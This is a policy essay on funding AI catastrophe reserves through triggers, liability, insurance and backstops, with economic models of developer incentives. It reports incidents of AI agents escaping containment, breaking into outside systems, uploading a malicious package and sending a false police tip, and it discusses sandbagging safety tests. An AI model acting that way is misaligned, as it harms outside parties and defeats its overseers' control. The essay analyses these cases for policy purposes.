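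Trout also doubts that courts could find enough smaller harms that are correlated with catastrophes. The clinical trial is a fairly convincing example, because deception could be dangerous in many settings. But if a model causes a power cut through an ordinary programming error, we may learn nothing about whether it would help someone make a weapon.

Even when a suitable case arises, Trout expects courts to improvise widely varying estimates of the risk and to ignore much of the available information. Trout prefers the survey that the fee on training runs would be based on. The survey would include the developers and pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

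Weil replies that individual juries do not have to be accurate, as long as their awards are not too high or too low on average, because developers will respond to what they expect to pay. This reply doesn't work for a developer that cannot afford the larger awards. Suppose it can pay at most $50 billion. If every jury awarded $100 billion, it would pay $50 billion each time. If half of them awarded $20 billion and half awarded $180 billion, the average award would still be $100 billion, but the developer would pay only $35 billion on average.

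Trout's remaining objection is that the threat of such a lawsuit is too vague to change how developers behave, and that they might get more for their money by hiring good lawyers than by funding safety research. A fee for each training run is easier to plan for, though Weil, too, objects to charges based only on a model's size.

The most serious limitation, which Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability*, is that near-miss damages would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. On the podcast he adds that a near miss does not have to happen, as long as developers believe one will probably come before the catastrophe. He also worries that developers might learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without removing the underlying danger. He says governments will need other policies for risks without warning shots.

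### Computing power as a trigger

Computing power is a simpler trigger than a capability test. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so the duty to pay could begin months before the model exists.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a more limited use of compute thresholds. Regulators would use them to find models that might be risky, then require notification and testing, and the test results would help determine the safeguards. If a reserve worked this way, crossing a threshold would lead only to a test, and the developer would have to pay only if the test showed that the model was dangerous.

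But this works only if the dangerous models cross the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Some used far fewer. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

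backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. The disclosure therefore shows that a developer can reach the frontier without crossing the threshold, but not that the threshold misses the very best models.

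How much this matters depends on whether the threshold applies to the model or the developer. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, applies it to the model, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's bill applies the same number to the developer. A company that has done one training run above 10^26 operations is also liable for its smaller models if they are capable of causing a catastrophe and then cause one. A reserve law written this way would exempt Anthropic only if none of its training runs had crossed the threshold.

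Another solution is a lower threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers, which McCandlish thinks might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a strong objection to a funding duty that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it would be much weaker if the duty applied only to developers above a certain revenue, as some of California's rules do.

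Epoch AI warns that any fixed compute threshold will also catch more models over time unless governments raise it, because developers keep using more computing power. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many harmless models while missing some dangerous ones.

Measuring runs in effective compute, as Trout does for the fee on training runs, would correct for better algorithms. If algorithms had become four times as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 2 × 10^26. But a government agency would have to estimate the efficiency gain, and developers usually keep the details of their training secret.

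Pachocki's proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, which measures a model's errors in predicting text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. According to Kaplan's article, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.902 for its o3 model, but scored only 137 on an index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. A trigger set at a loss of 0.89 would have required OpenAI to fund a reserve for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Developers may be able to game these tests too, but the tests are more closely related to the danger than pretraining loss is.

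### Would the 2026 intrusions have counted?

Several developers reported incidents in mid-2026 that could count as near misses. Within weeks of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026).

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four of the company's cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

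In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam.

Whether any of these incidents would have triggered a reserve depends on the wording of the law. The answers in the table are judgments, and a court might disagree with some of them.

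| Possible trigger | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Claude's break-ins during tests | Claude's false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model causes catastrophic harm | No | No | No |
| A model evades its developer's control | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Without meaningful human oversight, a model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Probably | Probably | No |
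| A model enters an outside system without permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model causes a harm that victims can sue over and that is linked to a larger risk | Probably | Possibly | Probably not |

The Future of Life Institute's bill requires actual catastrophic harm, so none of these incidents would have counted. The wording about control, cyberattacks and crimes comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, and a bill before the Illinois General Assembly uses similar wording. Under SB 53, such conduct counts only if it could contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, but a reserve law could drop that condition. OpenAI's models clearly evaded control when they escaped from a sealed environment. Anthropic had connected the Claude models to the internet by mistake, so they did not need to escape, and they were carrying out the task it had given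 them. Anthropic could therefore argue that they had not evaded anyone's control. A regulator could answer that, by Anthropic's own account, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly continued.

The wording about cyberattacks and crimes would cover a model that broke into a hospital's computers, even if it stole nothing. But the conduct must also lack meaningful human oversight, and the developers could argue that their staff were overseeing the security tests, even though nobody had meant the models to attack real systems.

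For intrusions, the best of these triggers is probably entry without permission. It does not depend on who was overseeing the model or on what the model believed or intended, so it would apply even if testers had told the model that everything was a simulation. It would miss the false police tip, because anyone can use a public tip form. It would also count trivial cases, such as a model that opens one page with a leaked password, so the law would need to set a minimum level of seriousness.

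Weil's scheme would need a victim who could sue. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks. That makes the breach the most promising case for near-miss damages, though current law does not provide them. A court would still have to estimate how likely the breach was to turn into something far worse, and there is no agreed way to do this.

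A near-miss trigger could also fail if it applied only to models above a compute threshold. According to McCandlish, a threshold of 10^26 operations had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the police tip, is one of Anthropic's small models.

A broad trigger would already have affected much of the industry. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. At $500 million per incident, 24 incidents would have put $12 billion into reserves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would probably be paying by now, so for them the result would be much like an anticipatory reserve. The main difference would be that startups without an incident would not have to pay.

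The incidents also bear on Weil's worry about warning shots, because they suggest that AI agents may well cause small cybersecurity failures before a catastrophic one. They are much weaker evidence that small failures would precede an engineered pandemic, where the first visible sign of danger could be a successful attack.

A near-miss trigger also depends on someone noticing and reporting the near miss. The Philadelphia police objected that it had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. California's panel wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, but a shorter deadline does not help if the developer has not noticed what its model did.

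## The case that no reserve would be enough

Every scheme so far assumes that money can compensate victims, make developers more careful, or both. Some critics argue that no sum could make up for the largest harms. Others doubt that liability and insurance change how companies behave, even when the harm is small enough to pay for.

### Harms that money cannot repair

In October 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the progressive news site Common Dreams published an essay urging that the sale wait until Congress passed a licensing law. Its author begins with limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the assumption that someone will insure against, regulate or compensate for the harm that companies do to others. When a chemical plant explodes, victims can turn to insurance, bonds and compensation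 funds. Those tools work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards, and the author argues that nobody could pay for a catastrophic or existential harm.

The author would therefore require frontier developers to get a federal licence before selling shares. Independent experts would test each model before release. The government could pause training or deployment, even if the developer had already promised to pay for the computers. Executives who certified a model as safe without due care would be personally liable, and neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf.

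The essay also explains that the share sale mattered because, once pension funds hold the shares, millions of households stand to lose money if a government slows AI development. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November, as Krudy reported, so a future pause will probably face the opposition the author predicted.

Even this author does not reject reserves, since the licence would also require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". That seems right, because a power to halt models would still leave some risk. Under the bill that Anthropic has been offering Congress, the government could block a model only for an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold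 Before Models Can Be Halted*. So a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in the next year would probably stay on sale.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) doubts that licensing can do what its supporters hope. Weil argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no set of rules could guarantee safety short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. This is a good objection to detailed safety rules, but a weaker one to a power to halt releases, because a regulator can stop a release without knowing how to fix the model.

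### How far the money would go

The table compares some sums with two catastrophes, one that does $100 billion of direct damage and one the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout and colleagues estimate the pandemic's direct, health-related losses at over $10 trillion for the United States alone.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $100 billion | Share of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for one AI policy | $50 million | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
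| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks | $300 million | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| American nuclear operators' insurance and premiums | $16.3 billion | 16% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's June holdings and later share sales | $237 billion | All of it | 2.4% |
| Capital of all American property and casualty insurers | Roughly $1 trillion | All of it | 10% |

The last row overstates what would be available for AI harms, since insurers also hold that capital against hurricanes, fires and everything else they cover. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but not thousands of claims from one faulty model.

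A reserve funded by the richest developers could plausibly pay for a $100 billion catastrophe, but not for a pandemic. If a pandemic killed a million people, the deaths alone would come to $10 trillion at $10 million per life, and victims who collected everything Anthropic had would recover about 2% of that. A reserve could not compensate for human extinction, because no one would be left to receive the money.

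A full reserve would also leave much of the damage from smaller catastrophes uncompensated. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $14 billion for deaths and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest came from frightened people and businesses cutting back. Courts generally do not award damages for lost business to people who suffered no injury or property damage, so an ordinary compensation fund would have left out more than half of the cost.

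### What cyber insurance did for security

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, are sceptical of insurance even for harms that insurers can afford to cover. Their 2025 paper, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describes a meeting the US Department of Homeland Security held in 2012 on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

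The market grew, but the discounts mostly did not appear. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. An unexpected jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers also relied on questionnaires to judge customers, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry.

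Insurance can make customers less careful if premiums depend only on their revenue. Take a company with a 2 per cent chance each year of a $100 million breach. A better security system costs $500,000 a year and would halve that chance, saving $1 million a year on average. The company should buy the system if it is uninsured. If it is fully insured, it would spend $500,000 and save nothing, because its premium would stay the same.

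In a later article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often helped customers avoid lawsuits rather than attacks. The lawyers insurers supplied after a breach sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. As a result, insurers lost the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked. They may learn even less about AI, since the victim of a cyberattack may never discover that a model wrote the malicious code.

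Some people judge cyber insurers' record more kindly. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say the insurers often lack good evidence about which protections matter most. CSIS accepts most of Schwarcz and Wolff's history but concludes that AI insurers should start with outside inspectors and a shared database of incidents, because cyber insurers had no way to see inside their customers' systems.

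Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is strongest for an ordinary market, where an insurer that asks hard questions loses customers to one that does not. A mutual owned by five frontier developers would not have this problem. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes such a mutual, which would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout, who also works there, expects insurance to improve behaviour most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers put less pressure on companies to prevent them.

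A mutual would still have few catastrophes to learn from, and its inspectors would have to decide which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face the same difficulty. They want governments to start by requiring incident reports, audits and tests, which would also help insurers. They accept that insurers may price some AI risks well, such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count.

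### Deterrence without compensation

Supporters of charges for AI risk can answer that a levy can work without compensating anyone. If it makes a dangerous training run expensive enough, the developer may cancel the run or make it safer, even when the possible harm is human extinction. The developer pays while it still exists, so the levy avoids the main weakness of liability.

At $10 million per life, the deaths of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion. If a training run had a 1 in 1 million chance of causing them, a levy equal to the expected loss would be $3.4 billion, which a rich developer could pay. At 1 in 100,000 the levy would be $34 billion. At 1 in 10,000 it would be $340 billion, more than Anthropic's recent holdings and share sales combined, so it would work as a ban. Nobody has evidence that can distinguish between these probabilities, so for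 extinction the choice between a levy and a ban depends almost entirely on a guess. A government that believed the 1 in 10,000 figure should refuse a licence.

Weil similarly argues that a government can tax carbon because we know fairly well how much each ton adds to climate change, but nobody can say how much a particular decision at an AI company adds to the risk of catastrophe. This is one reason he prefers lawsuits, including the near-miss damages discussed earlier. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that the largest harm these damages can deter depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, damages can deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With an insurable limit of $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, enough to cover a pandemic. With only 10 near misses, it is $100 billion.

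Even if no reserve could cover the largest harms, that may not matter if the precautions that prevent smaller harms also prevent the largest ones. A developer that keeps its models from breaking into outside companies, for fear of a $5 billion lawsuit, has probably also made it harder for them to attack a power grid. Better protection against theft would help against both petty criminals and terrorists. But teaching a chatbot to stop giving bad medical advice does nothing to stop it from explaining how to make a virus. And a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control might never cause the small harms that would make its developer worry. Weil shares this concern but sees no strong reason to expect such an outcome.

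The most convincing reply is that the money can pay for prevention. Suppose the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic caused with the help of AI is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Spending $1 billion a year on prevention would be worthwhile if it reduced that loss by a tenth. If the government saved the $1 billion for victims instead, it would cover one ten-thousandth of their losses. The money could also pay for safety research, which even fully liable developers would be tempted to leave to their rivals.

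Prevention works best where people already know what to buy. Vaccine research, stocks of masks and early detection of outbreaks would help against an engineered virus, whichever model helped design it. Money can also pay for research on preventing a loss of control over AI, but that research might fail. Money spent on prevention is no longer available if a catastrophe happens anyway, so a government that wants to compensate the victims of a $100 billion disaster still needs a reserve or a promise to pay.

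Some harms fall outside nearly all of these measures for legal reasons. Voters generally cannot sue over a disinformation campaign that swings an election. If one company publishes research that leads a rival to rush out a dangerous model, the model's victims have no realistic claim against the first company. Governments are also hard to deter with lawsuits or fees, so charging developers would have less effect if a state took over frontier AI.

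### Why the government ends up paying

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies should not get "a blank check on liability". He argued that the best guarantee of safety was that developers would have to answer for what they built, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

The government can keep its promise not to limit a developer's liability and still end up paying, because unlimited liability does not help victims once the developer has run out of money. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly say beforehand that it will abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry collapse. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, for example, the US Congress gave airlines $5 billion, offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, limited their liability to their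 insurance cover and created a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion.

A frontier developer that banks and hospitals relied on could expect similar treatment. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to avoid needing one, an effect economists call charity hazard. Some on the right, as well as the left, suspect AI companies of expecting a rescue. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, speculates that AI companies may be asking for regulation because they want the state to protect them from ruinous lawsuits.

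If the government will pay in any case, it has good reason to charge for the promise in advance. Suppose it agrees to cover up to $100 billion above what the industry can pay, and the chance of having to pay the full amount is 0.5 per cent a year. The promise is then worth $500 million a year, or $100 million for each of five developers, and taxpayers give that away if the government charges no fee. Trout's levy on training runs is one way to collect the fee. The government could also demand better security or more disclosure in return, as Trout and colleagues suggest. It could also give insurers summaries of its classified tests of dangerous models.

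Even a federal promise has limits. Congress can borrow enormous sums, as it showed by spending more than $4 trillion on its response to COVID-19. But in a disaster of that size, most taxpayers are also victims, so the government largely compensates people with money that they or their children will have to repay.

### The terrorism programme

The United States already provides a backstop for terrorism insurance without charging a premium in advance. Insurers and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism after the 2001 attacks, and lenders would not finance large buildings without that coverage. Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

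The act applies once the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's insured losses pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, and total cover is capped at $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

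The Treasury can later recover some or all of this through a surcharge on business insurance policies, and it must do so for smaller losses. The surcharge works much like a retrospective premium, except that businesses with no connection to the attack pay it.

The programme has done part of its job by getting insurers to sell terrorism cover again, but the rest is untested. Mike Flood, the congressman who sponsored the latest renewal, says nobody has ever made a claim under the programme, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made insured companies less careful.

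TRIA has also been hard to end. Congress meant it to last three years, but in June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it for another seven. The Senate passed its own seven-year extension in September without a recorded vote. At the end of that month the two chambers still disagreed on some thresholds, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*. A free backstop for AI would probably be just as hard to withdraw or start charging for.

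The existing programme would do little for people harmed by AI. It can cover a cyberattack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might apply if terrorists used a model to shut down a power grid. It would not cover an accident, or an attack that a model carried out on its own.

### Calls for a federal AI backstop

Some industry officials want the US government to back AI liabilities, according to Hindustan Times. The most developed recent plan, from CSIS, would copy the layers of nuclear insurance, with roughly $500 million from private insurance, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law now but activate it in stages, because without data on losses nobody knows how much protection to offer.

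The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe and specify who certifies one. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, whose insurers argued that a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war and therefore not covered. The $1.4 billion dispute was not settled until January 2024.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, and that a market will develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This is wrong if developers get the backstop for free, because under the earlier assumptions they would receive protection worth $5 billion over ten years even without a catastrophe, and might take more risks as a result.

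Weil has a more basic objection to the nuclear model for AI, which is that it caps what the company at fault can owe. He wants developers to bear the whole risk of catastrophe until someone knows how to make their models safe. He argues that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

A government can pay victims without capping the developer's liability. It could compensate them quickly, take over their claims and sue the developer for the full amount. Shareholders could still lose everything they had invested, and taxpayers would cover only what the developer could not repay.

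## How the timing of payment changes a developer's incentives

Even if a government could take everything a developer owned after a catastrophe, that threat might not be enough to make the developer careful. Calculations of how large the threat must be usually start from the model in Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

### Shavell's judgment-proof firm

A firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The more it spends, the lower the chance of an accident, *p(x)*. An accident does harm *h*, and the firm has assets *y*, which are smaller than *h*. Society is best off if the firm chooses the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

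*x* + *p(x)h*

But the firm can't lose more than its assets, so it minimises a different total:

*x* + *p(x)y*

It therefore spends too little on care, and nothing at all if its assets are low enough.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that its model causes $1,000 billion of harm. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The yearly savings from the precaution are:

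- for society: 0.3% × $1,000 billion = $3 billion
- for the developer: 0.3% × $100 billion = $0.3 billion

A $1 billion precaution that saves society $3 billion is worth taking, but the developer won't pay for it if its own savings are only $0.3 billion. The developer would need about $333 billion at stake for the precaution to be worth its cost.

The developer also has too much incentive to release the model. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $0.5 billion a year in damages, so it would release a model that earned $0.6 billion a year even if the expected harm was $5 billion.

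A judgment-proof developer has even less reason to take precautions that make a catastrophe smaller than to take those that make it less likely. If a faster way of shutting the model down halved the harm to $500 billion, society would save $2.5 billion a year. The developer would save nothing, because it would still lose its $100 billion in a catastrophe. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) adapts Shavell's model to this kind of precaution and finds that it could be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity completely.

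All of this assumes strict liability. The incentive is stronger under a negligence rule, because a developer that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts treated the precaution as proper care, taking it would save the developer its whole expected loss of $0.5 billion. That is still too little to motivate the developer to take the precaution, but it would need only $200 billion at stake instead of $333 billion. However, a developer that took the precaution would pay nothing towards the remaining $2 billion a year of expected harm, so it might still release models that do more harm than good.

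A firm can also reduce how much it could lose. If the developer moved the model into a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets, and courts did not hold the parent company liable, the precaution would be worth only $3 million a year to the developer.

### Requiring assets or insurance

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two common remedies. A government can bar firms with less than a certain amount of money from a dangerous activity, or it can require those firms to buy liability insurance.

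An asset requirement keeps out the poorest firms, which would take the least care, but it does not change how the remaining firms behave. If the law required $50 billion, the developer with $100 billion would already qualify and would still decline the precaution. The requirement also shuts out some firms that ought to take part because they could pay for the harm they cause on average, even though they could not pay for a whole accident. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

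Insurance can give the developer a stronger incentive. If an insurer could cover the full $1,000 billion and charged the expected loss, the developer would pay $5 billion a year, or $2 billion with the precaution. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it expects to lose only $0.5 billion a year without insurance. But if the law required the policy, the developer would take the precaution to get the lower price.

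That works only if the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, full cover removes even the developer's $0.3 billion incentive to be careful. Cyber insurance policies priced on revenue have the same problem. Shavell finds that an asset requirement may be the better policy when the insurer can't observe precautions.

Nobody sells $1,000 billion of cover, and the amounts that insurers might sell are too small for the price to affect the developer's decision much. Even if the $2 billion policy discussed earlier cost $200 million a year, a discount matching the 60 per cent cut in risk would save the developer only $120 million, far less than the $1 billion the precaution costs. If the law required the developer to have cover, an insurer could still get it to take the precaution by making that a condition of cover.

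### Paying early without a price on risk

A flat levy doesn't affect whether the developer takes the precaution. If the developer owes $2 billion a year either way, the precaution still costs $1 billion and saves about $0.3 billion. Like the old nuclear fees, a flat levy can discourage a release but gives the developer no reason to make it safer.

The levy slightly weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions because it leaves the developer with less to lose. Shavell gives the example of a person with $200,000 who faces a possible $1 million claim and pays $30,000 for insurance that covers half of it. An accident would still bankrupt this person, who now has only $170,000 to lose. A developer that pays a $2 billion levy out of $100 billion in assets has $98 billion left, so the precaution is worth $294 million to it instead of $300 million.

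A reserve differs from a levy if the developer gets the money back when no harm occurs. Suppose the developer puts $80 billion into a trust for victims. A catastrophe would still cost it $100 billion, made up of the $80 billion in the trust and the $20 billion outside it. The precaution is therefore worth $0.3 billion, as before.

The trust does stop the developer from spending the $80 billion. Without it, the developer could pay $60 billion to its shareholders, which would leave $40 billion at stake and make the precaution worth $120 million. With the trust, it could pay out at most $20 billion, and the precaution would still be worth $240 million. But if the developer could never get the $80 billion back, it would have only $20 billion to lose, and the precaution would be worth $60 million. A fund that keeps every contribution is good for victims, but it gives the developer less reason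 to be careful than one that returns the money.

A large enough reserve of new money would persuade the developer to take the $1 billion precaution. If it raised another $233 billion from investors and locked it in the trust, it would have $333 billion at stake, just enough to make it willing. At the lost returns assumed earlier, $80 million a year for each $1 billion, the extra money would cost the developer about $19 billion a year, far more than the precaution itself.

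### A levy that follows the risk

Suppose a government agency charges the developer an annual levy equal to its expected harm. The levy is $5 billion without the precaution and $2 billion with it. The developer therefore spends $1 billion on the precaution to save $3 billion, as society would want. In Trout's terms, risk-based premiums draw expected losses forward. The developer could never pay $1,000 billion after a catastrophe, but it can pay $5 billion a year beforehand.

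The agency doesn't have to price the risk exactly. The precaution saves the developer money if it lowers the levy by more than $1 billion, so the levy only has to reflect a little over a third of the true difference in risk. If the developer also remained liable with its own $100 billion, the levy would only have to reflect a little under a quarter of that difference.

The size of the discount affects a developer's care more than the size of the levy does, a point Trout makes about insurance premiums. If the agency thought the risk was 1.5 per cent without the precaution and 1.2 per cent with it, the levy would be far too high, but the developer would still save $3 billion by taking the precaution. The excessive levy might, however, lead the developer not to release a model that was worth having. If the agency put both risks at a tenth of their true values, the discount would be only $0.3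 billion, and the developer would decline the precaution again.

A large discount also gives the developer a reason to fake the precaution. If it could convince the agency with $0.1 billion of paperwork, it would save $3 billion and remain just as dangerous. So the agency has to inspect developers as well as estimate their risks.

*Funding deposit insurance* (Oosthuizen and Zalla, 2022), a European Central Bank paper, studies a similar choice for banks. In their model, banks take more risk by offering savers higher interest rates, and a policymaker can charge riskier banks more. They compare a fund built from these risk-adjusted premiums with a system in which taxpayers cover all losses after a crisis. With the fund, the expected share of banks that fail each year drops from 0.66 per cent to 0.16 per cent.

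This comparison changes the timing and the pricing together. The policymaker also insures a larger share of deposits when there is a fund, which itself makes bank runs less likely. But the model helps to separate timing from pricing, because premiums reduce failures only through the risk adjustment. Taking premiums from every bank just before a shock makes failures more likely, since the banks have less money left to repay savers. The best policy in the model is to collect from the banks that survive the shock and save the money for the next one.

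This result about timing applies only partly to AI. A bank can fail because it runs short of cash, whereas a lack of cash doesn't directly make an AI model dangerous. But a nearly bankrupt developer might cut its safety staff to pay the levy, so an agency might want to let it pay a few months later.

In the paper, the policymaker also reduces banks' premiums once their fund is large enough, although this may encourage them to take more risk. Similarly, an AI levy that stopped when the fund reached its target would stop rewarding precautions. To keep the incentive without enlarging the fund, the government could continue the levy and share the proceeds equally among the developers, so that safer ones received more than they paid.

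### When rivals share the bill

Suppose the developer has four rivals with $100 billion each, and the law makes them pay whatever the developer cannot. Together, the five companies could pay $500 billion, half of the harm. The precaution would cost $1 billion and save them 0.3 per cent of that $500 billion, or $1.5 billion a year.

The companies as a group should therefore want the precaution, but each one saves only $0.3 billion, so none will pay for it alone. If all five split the cost, each would pay $0.2 billion and come out $0.1 billion ahead. If one refused, the other four could pay $0.25 billion each and still gain $0.05 billion, while the fifth would save $0.3 billion without paying anything. If two refused, the remaining three would have to pay $0.33 billion each to save $0.3 billion, so they would back out too.

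The temptation is stronger if all five companies are equally dangerous and each needs its own $1 billion precaution. If we ignore years with more than one catastrophe, each precaution saves each of the five companies $0.3 billion.

| Who takes the precaution | Yearly gain for a company that takes it | Yearly gain for a company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| All five | $0.5 billion | – |
| Four of the five | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
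| Only one | A loss of $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |
| None | – | $0 |

A company is $0.7 billion better off without the precaution, whatever the others do. The five would need an enforceable agreement, for example through a mutual insurer that could inspect and expel its members.

Sharing the bill doesn't guarantee that developers would agree to police each other. Trout points out that American nuclear operators had been liable for retrospective premiums since 1975, but formed a mutual insurer and an effective body for policing each other only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This is fairly weak evidence, since they had had only four years to organise before the accident.

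### Staying below a threshold

A danger trigger gives a developer a new reason to stay below the threshold, because doing so avoids the reserve. Suppose a developer must hold $25 billion in trust if its model fails a safety test. At the same rate of lost returns as before, this would cost $2 billion a year, so the developer would pay up to that amount to pass the test.

A developer might get its model below the threshold by making the model safer or by weakening the test, for example by giving testers less time or training the model to do badly on the test questions. The table assumes that the $1 billion precaution would get the model below the threshold and that weakening the test would cost $0.1 billion.

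| Choice | Yearly cost | Expected loss in a catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test and fund the reserve | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Take the precaution | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Weaken the test | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The developer would rather weaken the test than take the precaution or fund the reserve. If the last two were its only options, the trigger would work very well, because it would get the developer to take a precaution that a flat levy could not, and the developer would never have to fund the reserve.

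Auditors could change this without catching every case. Suppose a developer caught weakening the test has to fund the reserve after all. If the chance of being caught is 50 per cent, the expected cost of weakening the test rises to $1.6 billion, and the developer does better by taking the precaution. Any chance above 30 per cent is enough in this example. Auditing would be harder if the developer ran the tests itself, and competition already puts pressure on testing. Trout cites press reports that leading developers have rushed tests for dangerous abilities, or run them only after releasing the model, even though they did not face a $2 billion payment for failing.

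A developer's incentives also depend on what the trigger measures. If the trigger depended only on a test of whether a model can help design a virus, it wouldn't measure how well the developer protects the model from thieves. The developer could spend $1 billion on security, make a catastrophe much less likely and still owe the full reserve. It would have a reason to make the model less capable, but no new reason to guard it better.

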